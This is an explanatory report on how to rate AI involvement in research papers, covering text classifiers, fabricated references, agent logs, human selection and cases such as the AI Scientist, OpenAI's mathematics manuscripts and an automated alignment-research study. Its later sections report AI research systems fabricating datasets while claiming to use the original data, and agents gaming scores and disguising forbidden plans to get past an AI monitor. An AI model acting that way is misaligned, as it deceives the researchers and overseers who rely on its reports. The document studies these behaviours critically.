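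Word lists also go out of date. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025) reports that Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that some typical AI words began to appear less often in late 2024, possibly because authors had started telling the models to avoid them.

### Classifying individual texts

A classifier is a model trained to predict whether a text came from an AI. In 2026, NeurIPS used one called Pangram on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view and often report no experiments. Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those where the probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its text in flagged windows. A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window,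 though humans may still have written many of the sentences.

| Venue | Papers | Score of at least 50% | Score of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| FAccT (a conference on fairness and accountability), 2022 | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
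| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

According to Pangram, whose AI-text classifier produced the figures, 61% of submissions to ICLR 2026 were mostly human-written and 9% had more than 50% AI content.

The figures depend on the detector's settings. When NeurIPS reran the test with windows of about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. With smaller windows, a few AI sentences are less likely to get a long passage flagged, but the detector also misses more AI text. Of ten papers that ChatGPT wrote entirely, all scored at least 90% with the default windows, but only seven did with the smaller ones.

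Detection can also lead to false accusations. The organisers cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, which predate ChatGPT, was falsely flagged, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. He and Bu warn that their own methods may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI writing.

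NeurIPS also tested how Pangram responds to different kinds of help, using passages from ten of the old FAccT papers. Pangram flagged none of the passages after edits that the track allowed, such as proofreading and light copyediting, and none in which a model had written only the last 20% or less. It did flag passages that a model had written from scratch or from a person's one-sentence plan. Ten passages are too few to establish error rates, but the results suggest that a very high score reflects more than a grammar check.

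The track required papers to be substantially human-written, and the organisers rejected 178 submissions without review. They rejected 22 of these on a lower score because the authors had denied using AI or had not declared any use. For another 123 submissions, they asked the authors for evidence that they had followed the rule.

### What the wording cannot show

All of these methods are based only on a paper's wording. He and Bu concede that their estimates cannot distinguish polishing text from generating it. Classifiers make that distinction somewhat better, but neither method can detect whether an AI chose the research question, wrote the programs or ran the experiments.

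The errors can be large in both directions. The eigenweights paper from the previous section would probably pass as human because Feng wrote the final text, although AI produced all the mathematics. If a researcher spent a year on experiments without AI and then had a model write the paper from her notes, that paper could score 100%. The NeurIPS track allowed AI in the research and restricted it only in the writing, so its 178 rejections are no evidence about who did the research behind those papers.

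An invented reference is a more specific trace, because anyone can look for the cited work and fail to find it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found that about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. People still need to check the results of automated searches for such references. The software that ICLR used had a high false positive rate and flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper.

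An invented reference suggests that a model supplied it and nobody looked it up. This is good evidence of carelessness at that point in the writing, but weak evidence about the rest of the work. An agent that checks its own references won't leave invented ones in the paper, however much of the research it did.

### Prompts, logs and code histories

To find out who did the research, a rater needs records made at the time. Several kinds may exist, each useful for answering a different question.

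**Prompts and replies** show how much the human specified. The hypothesis came from the model if a researcher asked for "an interesting question about agreeable chatbots" and the reply contained the paper's hypothesis, but from the researcher if she described it and asked for criticism. The interaction cards described in the previous section summarise such exchanges.

**Agent logs** list the commands an agent ran, the errors it met and when a human stepped in. They are the best evidence of the AI's part in running experiments, which the paper's text doesn't show. A rater can often tell level 3 from level 4 on Epoch's rubric by reading the human messages in the log.

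**Code histories** record each saved change to the programs, with a date and an account name. They can show that 4,000 lines appeared in ten minutes, which is faster than anyone could type. The account name is less reliable as evidence of who wrote the code, because an agent's changes on a researcher's computer may appear under her name unless the software labels them, and a person may paste in code from a chatbot.

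**Version histories of the text** do the same for the writing. NeurIPS asked 123 teams for evidence, and each had to link to such a history and identify one version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final one. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked the result. The organisers expect such records to become a standard requirement.

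These records have gaps too. Authors decide which conversations to publish, and can delete or rewrite parts of a history. A log from one agent won't include a conversation with a different chatbot or a decision two colleagues made in person. A draft from before the AI edits may already contain ideas that its author got from a model and typed in by hand. A record is therefore strong evidence that the AI did the work it shows, but only a complete record can establish that the AI did nothing else.

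Few papers come with such records, mainly because hardly anyone asks for them. ICLR's 2027 policy for authors requires a description of AI use but no prompts or logs. The conference encourages authors to submit code, but reviewers need not look at it. ICLR is stricter with reviewers. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a language model for any part of a review to hand over their original assessment and their exchanges with the model.

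Publishing the logs also takes work. They are bulky and contain confidential material, the same drawbacks Suchikova pointed out for prompts. At conferences with anonymous review, authors would also have to remove every name. A full log would clearly establish the agent's role, so authors who expect to lose points for that role have a reason not to publish one.

### When the sources disagree

The statement, the text and the records will sometimes point to different ratings. A rater can deal with most conflicts in five steps:

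1. Rate each stage separately, and use only evidence that bears on it. A classifier's score should never affect the rating for code or experiments.
2. Prefer records from the time of the work to descriptions that the authors wrote afterwards.
3. Consider which way the authors had reason to lean. At an ordinary conference, treat the reported AI use as a minimum. At Agents4Science, where the incentive ran the other way, treat it as a maximum.
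4. If the evidence fits several ratings, ask the authors for the missing record.
5. If they don't provide it, write down the range of possible ratings and the evidence behind it. Silence about a stage should count as "unknown", and never as "human".

In practice, these steps resolve the usual conflicts as follows:

| Conflict | Rating |
|---|---|
| The log contains more AI work than the authors reported | follow the log |
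| The authors reported more AI work than the log contains | follow the authors at an ordinary venue, since the log may be incomplete |
| The authors denied using AI, but a classifier flags most of the text | leave the writing unrated until they provide a version history |
| The authors reported an agent, but a classifier flags nothing | follow the authors; humans may have written the text |
| The authors wrote only that AI "assisted" | record every level that the word could cover |

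Suppose a team submits the invented paper on agreeable chatbots to an ordinary conference and states that "AI tools assisted with coding and experiments". A classifier flags 80% of the text. The team has also published the agent's log, which contains a one-paragraph request, nine days of work and two further messages from a researcher, one of them a correction.

The log shows that the code and the experiments are both at level 4 on Epoch's rubric, although the word "assisted" suggested level 2. The authors didn't mention writing, but a score of 80% makes it likely that a model wrote much of the text. That would be a C or a D on the Agents4Science scale. A B is possible if the model worked from a detailed human draft, so the rater asks for the version history. There is no evidence about the idea, so its entry stays "unknown". If the authors had followed ICLR's sample statement and declared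 that they used no AI for the hypothesis, the rater could have entered an A and noted that it relied only on their statement.

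## Accounting for human review and selection

After working out what the AI did, a rater must decide how human checks affect the rating. Someone looks at most AI-produced papers before they reach readers, and authors often describe this with a phrase such as "under human supervision". That phrase can refer to activities that leave a paper's level unchanged or to ones that amount to doing part of the research.

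### Five kinds of review

Suppose an agent writes twenty versions of the invented paper on agreeable chatbots.

- **Selecting:** a researcher reads all twenty and submits the best one.
- **Verifying:** she reruns the code, traces the numbers back to the logs and changes nothing.
- **Correcting:** she finds that the agent trained the comparison chatbot on the wrong conversations, and repairs the program herself.
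- **Redirecting:** halfway through the work, she tells the agent to stop asking the chatbots about their mistakes and to test them on questions with known answers.
- **Outside peer review:** three strangers read the submission for a conference and recommend accepting or rejecting it.

| Human activity | Effect on the paper's rating |
|---|---|
| Selecting among finished papers | none, but readers need to know how many there were |
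| Selecting among ideas or partial results | human work at that stage |
| Verifying without changes | human work at the checking stage only |
| Correcting | lowers the rating of the corrected stage, depending on how much changed |
| Redirecting | lowers the rating of the redirected stage, even if the message was short |
| Outside peer review | none |

Choosing a finished paper adds nothing to its contents, but a person who chooses among outputs while the paper is being produced may greatly influence it without writing any of it. For example, if she picks the best of ten outputs at each of four stages, she has chosen one path out of 10,000.

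Human verification doesn't reduce the AI's share of the code or the writing, so those stages can still be rated D on the Agents4Science checklist. On Epoch's rubric, though, a stage that needs human approval can score at most 4, and frequent redirection would lower it to 3.

Some cases are on the border between selecting and redirecting. A researcher who rejects a draft and says only "try again" is only selecting. If she adds that the fault lies in the training data, she is redirecting, because she has found the problem for the agent.

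### Why peer review leaves the level unchanged

Peer review should not disqualify a paper from counting as AI-authored. Conference reviewers also assess papers written by humans, and nobody considers them co-authors of those papers. A classification should treat AI papers the same way.

The same exemption doesn't cover correcting or redirecting the research, because a colleague who repairs the analysis in an ordinary paper, or talks the team out of a bad experiment, has done research and may have a claim to authorship. A reviewer's request for another experiment shouldn't itself affect the level. The level should depend on whether a human or the AI decides how to respond and does the work.

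One objection is that checking may be the hardest part of research done by AI, rather than a formality. *The AI Scientist-v2*, written by the developers of a paper-writing system, acknowledges in its abstract that verifying AI outputs takes a lot of time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on its attempts at the FirstProof problems, also says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

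Some errors in AI papers also can't be detected from the text. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues on two research systems. Both seemed at times to make up a dataset, run the analysis on it and report that they had used the original data. One reported up to 100% accuracy on a task where the researchers had added noise that made such a score impossible.

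Checking can use up most of the labour that AI saves. Suppose a paper would take humans 400 hours, and checking an AI's version takes 40. The saving is 90% if every AI paper is sound. If only one in eight is sound, people spend 320 hours checking for each sound paper, and the saving falls to 20%.

There is some evidence that checking is easier than this suggests, at least for machine-learning papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers criticised two papers written by agents and raised many of the flaws that human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

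The reply seems right about labour, and it identifies a gap in the argument from peer review. Human authors normally check their own work before outsiders see it. A researcher who does that checking for an agent takes over a stage of the authors' work, so that stage should be rated as human. The other stages keep their ratings, because her checking doesn't change who wrote the code.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

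The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with university researchers, combines several language models to produce machine-learning papers. In 2025 the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe how the team arrived at the three:

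| Step | What the AI produced | What humans kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | about 40, in two batches | 3 |
| Complete papers | several for each idea | 1 for each idea |
| Submissions | 3 | 1 scored above the acceptance threshold |

Humans supplied the workshop's theme and redirected the system at the idea stage by changing the prompt between the two batches to get more ideas about practical fields such as finance and agriculture. They then chose three ideas that fitted the theme, looked interesting and differed from one another. The system ran each idea several times from different random starting points, and the team submitted the most coherent and scientifically sound paper for each idea. Nobody edited the code, results or text.

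The successful paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. It reported that a certain way of training neural networks did not help them combine familiar elements in new ways. The team withdrew it after review, as agreed beforehand, so the organisers never made a final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) points out that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it.

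The later Nature article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit about selection than the company's announcements. The team reports that it "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". Its criteria were whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. The team submitted three papers to the workshop and none to any other venue. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three ordinary papers would on average have produced about two acceptances. The team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference.

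The publicity gave readers much less information. UBC Science said in its press release, *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), that the system could do a research project from beginning to end, "all without the assistance of humans". Sakana AI, in its summary of the Nature article, described "unedited, fully AI-generated papers" and did not mention the filtering.

Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a good reason not to lower the ratings for code, experiments, analysis and writing. It is less convincing for the idea, because humans changed the prompt for the second batch, which produced one of the three chosen ideas. Humans also did part of the checking, because the second criterion required someone to confirm that the code did what the paper claimed.

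People checked and approved the paper, which was almost entirely AI work, but that didn't make it reliable. The team's own inspection found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could seriously undermine the results. In Yamada and colleagues' summary, the workshop reviewers' main criticisms were about motivation and breadth, not the overlap.

### Zochi at ACL 2025

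A few months later, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had produced a paper accepted by a more selective venue, ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper was about getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. According to ACL (2025), the main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about a fifth.

Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* (2025) called Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review "independently" at a conference of that rank. A more cautious passage from Intology, in the forum post *zochi publishes a paper*, says that humans took part only in preparing the manuscript, "typically limited to figure creation, citation formatting, and minor fixes". The word "typically" means that this describes Intology's usual practice, not necessarily what people did for this paper.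 Kirgis and colleagues list two further human steps, internal review and the rebuttal (the authors' reply to the reviewers).

Formatting citations hardly affects a paper's level, but making figures might if the person also decided which results to show. "Internal review" could mean reading the paper and approving it, or finding an error and telling the system to fix it. A rebuttal can be a few polite sentences or a new argument for why the method works. The rating for writing could therefore be C or D, and humans did at least part of the checking.

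Sakana AI would probably have called this paper only partially AI-generated. It described another group's workshop papers that way in a footnote to its announcement, because people had written the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations by hand. A rule that disqualifies a paper for any human edit is easy to apply, but it ignores selection. People changed nothing in the AI Scientist's papers, but they chose 3 of 40 ideas, and may have influenced the research more by doing so than Zochi's users did by making figures.

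### Two AI papers that experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a better test than submitting AI-generated papers to conferences. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had worked on those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

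Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, 3,000 dollars of credit for language models and a separate budget for computing. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. During the runs, people intervened three times:

- They fixed a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools.
- They gave the agents 24 more hours after drafts arrived that the agents themselves rated "weak reject".
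- They asked for a more readable version, because the writing was incomprehensible.

Fixing the bug doesn't lower any rating, just as repairing a scientist's laptop doesn't make the technician a co-author. The extra day gave the agents time but no advice. The request for a rewrite redirected only the writing, so writing would be a 4 on Epoch's rubric. The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled the final documents themselves, so coding and running experiments would be a 5. The agents also chose the hypotheses, though humans posed the question.

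The experts gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the conclusions unsupported. The experts may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. A second model with different software, tried on one of the questions, failed in much the same way.

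Rejection does not change a paper's level of AI involvement either. An AI produced these two papers to almost the same extent as the AI Scientist's successful one, but a count of accepted papers would leave them out. Such a count depends on whether the work was good enough for a venue as well as on how much of it the AI did.

The failures also suggest why redirecting deserves more weight than the length of the instruction implies. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers objected to the basic design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A researcher might have needed only one sentence to tell them the dataset was too small and they should start again. Nobody tested whether this would have saved either paper, but the agents lacked that kind of judgement.

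### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, mostly using one fixed procedure. Exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose text people edited for readability. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that employees picked and grouped the results that seemed most significant to them.

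No group of referees could have read all this before publication. OpenAI relied partly on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For those results, a computer did the checking that normally takes mathematicians the longest.

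The rest were more exposed to error. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a wrong sign in one proof also invalidated a construction in two papers that depended on it. It revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Who made the repairs matters more for the rating than who found the errors. If employees corrected the 14 manuscripts themselves, they did human research work, but if they returned the proofs to the model with a note about the fault, they redirected the model.

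People also need to check whether a Lean proof's formal statement captures the original question and matches the written paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

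Lean cannot establish who had an idea first. When OpenAI released ten results in August, all with Lean proofs, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. A valid proof may also be uninteresting. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard examined 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof.

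Formal checking can therefore replace human verification of the logic, but humans still have to check the question, the credit and the match with the text. Many of the 722 papers would probably be rated A (essentially autonomous) on the DeepMind grid, because humans seem to have contributed no mathematics. But the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because they think the problems were too specific or unexpected for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, so a rater should enter "unknown" for the source of the idea.

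### One paper out of 3, or one out of 100

Imagine three laboratories that each announce one accepted AI paper.

| Laboratory | Generated | Submitted | Accepted | Accepted / submitted | Accepted / generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| South | 100 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1% |
| West | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

North, West and South each add one paper to a count of accepted papers, and the three papers could be equally good and have the same level of AI involvement. But North's system may produce an acceptable paper every third attempt, while West's needs about a hundred attempts. South's system is harder to judge because we don't know how its staff chose which three of 100 papers to submit. If those were the only decent ones, people did a lot of sorting, but if staff picked them at random, the system may be as good as North's.

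Even a poor system will probably succeed if its owners try often enough. If each submission has a probability p of acceptance, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one acceptance in n submissions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each submission independently has a 1/3 chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three is accepted is about 70%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one acceptance is 63% with 100 submissions and 95% with 300. At the $15 per paper mentioned at the start, 300 papers would cost $4,500.

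Conference decisions also involve a lot of luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many AI papers and announce only the acceptances.

One acceptance out of three submissions is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, even when no papers are held back. For the AI Scientist, the rate also depends on how many papers the system generated. Yamada and colleagues write that it ran each idea "multiple times". Five runs per idea would mean 15 papers and a rate of about 7%, while twenty runs would mean 60 papers and a rate below 2%. These rates are minimums, since some of the papers held back might also have passed. The team was open about its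 aim, which was to see whether the system could get at least one paper through review, not how often it could.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems. In August, it had given the cost of each of its ten solutions but not how many problems it had paid to attempt without success, as Willison (2026) noted. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because a family may cover more than one problem and employees may have left out correct results they thought unimportant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let other people work out what kinds of problem it can handle.

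Comparing an agent's papers with human papers is fair only if the laboratory reports how many papers the agent generated. Human researchers also abandon projects and leave weak results unpublished, and nobody asks them to report how many. But a failed human project takes months, which limits how many attempts can lie behind each paper, while an agent can generate a hundred papers without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

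### What authors should disclose

A report on an AI-produced paper should contain three kinds of information.

Authors should give separate counts of the ideas, complete runs, finished papers and submissions generated. They should also count crashed runs, earlier rounds and other venues. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, report two pilot runs, two main runs and one repeat with another model.

Readers need to know who selected the paper, at which stage, and by what criterion. A rule fixed in advance, such as submitting the first paper whose code runs without errors, involves much less human judgement than picking the paper that looks most convincing. If an AI reviewer made the selection, the authors should name the reviewer, since that selection isn't human work.

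The hours people spent on a paper measure how much labour the AI left to them, but not how much a short instruction mattered. Authors should therefore report the hours along with every correction and every message that changed the direction of the work, and publish the version from before the human edits if they can.

For the paper on agreeable chatbots, the disclosure might read:

> We gave the agent one question and ran it 20 times. Fourteen runs produced a complete paper. One of us read all 14 and chose the one with the clearest comparison between chatbots; we submitted no others. During the chosen run, she had sent the agent one message, asking for test questions with known answers. She spent 9 hours selecting, 16 verifying and 5 correcting. She replaced the training data for the comparison chatbot and had the agent rerun the experiments, but nobody edited the text.

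A rater can see from this that humans supplied the question and intervened in the design twice, once through the test questions and once through the training data. Design would be a 3 on Epoch's rubric, or a 4 if the rater thinks the agent made most of the other decisions. Running the experiments and writing would each be a 4. More than half of the human time went into verification, which the phrase "under human supervision" would not have shown.

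Agents can select results too. Shah and colleagues looked for cases in which research systems picked favourable datasets or reported only positive findings, and developed an algorithm to flag them. A researcher who generated one paper and submitted it unchanged could truthfully report that she had selected nothing, even if the agent had tried 30 datasets and written about the best two. For this reason, Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code. The disclosure should therefore also include the number of experiments the agent ran but left out.

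## Classifying safety research done with AI

The automated alignment researchers mentioned at the start are a good test of these scales, because their developers reported who set up the work, how many methods the agents tried and how often they cheated. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes these AI agents, which look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. The three researchers did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

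### What people decided in advance

The agents did not choose what to work on. Chen and colleagues picked ten alignment failures, all of them already widely studied:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | obeys an instruction hidden in the data or tool output it processes |
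| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | under pressure, states something that it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
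| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it should signal that it doesn't know |

For each failure, they chose three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on and another that the agents never saw. They admitted a benchmark only after looking through about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They also chose five small open models to repair and matched each failure with a model that had plenty of room for improvement.

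A method's score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

closed fraction = (score after training − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the agents' training. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises neglect of any one benchmark. Fractions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary mean of 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.

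Chen and colleagues also barred the agent from training the model to imitate the agent itself or any frontier model, using benchmark data in any form, or having a larger model generate the training data. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, whatever its safety score.

### What the agents proposed and ran

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

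1. The agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web and ranked a few candidate methods.
2. It described its first choice in a "mini-paper", which had a motivation, at least five references and details of the training, but no results.
3. It submitted its training program to two AI monitors. One checked the code against the rules, and the other compared it with the mini-paper.
4. It trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
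5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could read it.

Nobody could alter a mini-paper once the results were in, so an agent couldn't invent a rationale for a method afterwards.

The agents produced 1,601 methods in all, but for each failure they tended to settle on one technique from the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

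An AI judge, however, rated the agents' winning methods slightly more novel than human ideas for the same failures, with scores of 39 against 36 for sycophancy and 42 against 41 for power seeking. When Chen and colleagues had additional agents discard any proposal that the judge rated too ordinary, the scores rose to 64 and 66, and the methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In wider tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

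### How well the methods worked

For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations that might provoke a failure and scores the worst behaviour in each. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length.

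The repairs may have weakened the model's general abilities by too little for the check to detect. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. With so few test questions, the check can reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

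Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran a method to try to get a better score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the cheating became a reported method. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the 39 cases, so the count would miss any cheating that Claude doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work from 2026 by Wen and others as evidence that such agents are prone to cheating.

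In a more ambitious trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution scored 65% for alignment on Petri. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. In this trial the agent could create training data but not propose new training methods, so people had decided more of the design in advance.

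### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. All 28 had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

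The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from every experiment, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about five points too high on average.

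The human ideas also did poorly on the check on general abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed it and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result could have trained the model more gently and tried again. Chen and colleagues add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at leading labs may have more time and resources to develop an idea.

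The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, the literature survey or the monitors, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, but the agents in both had read the same survey of published research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They did only one run per condition, but the drop suggests that the agents drew heavily on what people had already worked out.

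### Rating the study stage by stage

The study contains two pieces of research: the agents' search for a way to repair a model, and the human team's investigation of how well agents can do this. For the search, reasonable ratings on the Agents4Science letters and Epoch's levels would be:

| Stage | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | B or C, 3 | people chose the failure and defined success; agents chose the method |
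| Design | C, 3 or 4 | people fixed the tests, models and limits; agents designed the training |
| Code | D, 5 | agents wrote the training programs and an AI monitor approved them |
| Running experiments | D, 5 | agents ran the training without a person approving each run |
| Analysis | D, 5 | agents read the scores and decided what to try next |
| Writing | D, 5 | agents wrote the mini-papers |
| Checking | D, 5 | AI monitors and an automatic evaluator checked the methods |

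The first row is the most debatable. A rater who treats the failure as an assignment, like a question a supervisor gives a student, could rate the idea D, 4, because no person suggested a method. But the benchmarks gave the agents more guidance than a question would, by showing after every attempt whether they were getting closer. People had also chosen and inspected the benchmarks.

The published paper needs a separate rating. Chen and colleagues studied whether agents could do this kind of research, using the agents' 1,601 methods as data. The researchers describe the choice of failures, the rules and the tests as their own work, so the paper's idea and design appear to be mostly human. They used Claude models for some of the analysis, such as sorting the methods into families and scoring their complexity. They don't state in the main text whether AI helped write the paper, so the entry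 for writing should be "unknown".

Chen and colleagues' paper lists three authors, all human. That is reasonable for a paper about agents, but anyone searching bylines for automated safety research would miss it. The same search would find the jailbreak-detection paper from Agents4Science, which declares an AI as its main author even though people stepped in at several points. Chen and colleagues' agents seem to have needed less human help with the coding and experiments.

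### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

A single study can't show how much of an organisation's research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of this, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it from Slack messages, documents and other internal work records. Claude models then rated the sampled tasks on Epoch's scale.

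AI led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at level 3 (collaborates) or higher, so about two thirds was at level 3. People still made the main decisions and combined the parts in most of the research.

None of the areas measured had reached level 5. Mint describes that level as an AI system identifying a problem, working out what to do, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it without human involvement. Epoch's own level 5 applies to single tasks and doesn't require the AI to find the problem. The coding in Chen and colleagues' study would meet Epoch's definition, but the project as a whole would not meet Mint's stricter one, because people identified the problems. An area can therefore be below level 5 even if people didn't take part in every task.

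#### Whether the index covers safety research

The 26% figure covers AI research and development as a whole, and the figure for safety research alone could be almost anything. Suppose safety made up a tenth of the rated work. The total would still be 26% if AI led none of the safety research and about 29% of the rest, or if it led all of the safety research and about 18% of the rest.

Mint's separate safety figures measure computing power. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the AI-driven part of that research.

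If both estimates are right, agents accounted for a larger share of the computing power used in safety research than in other research. But that share is weak evidence of who did the work. One large training run launched by people can use more computing power than thousands of small experiments launched by agents, which would make capabilities research look less automated than it is. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls the figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. In such a project, an agent could account for much of the computing even if a person did nearly all the thinking.

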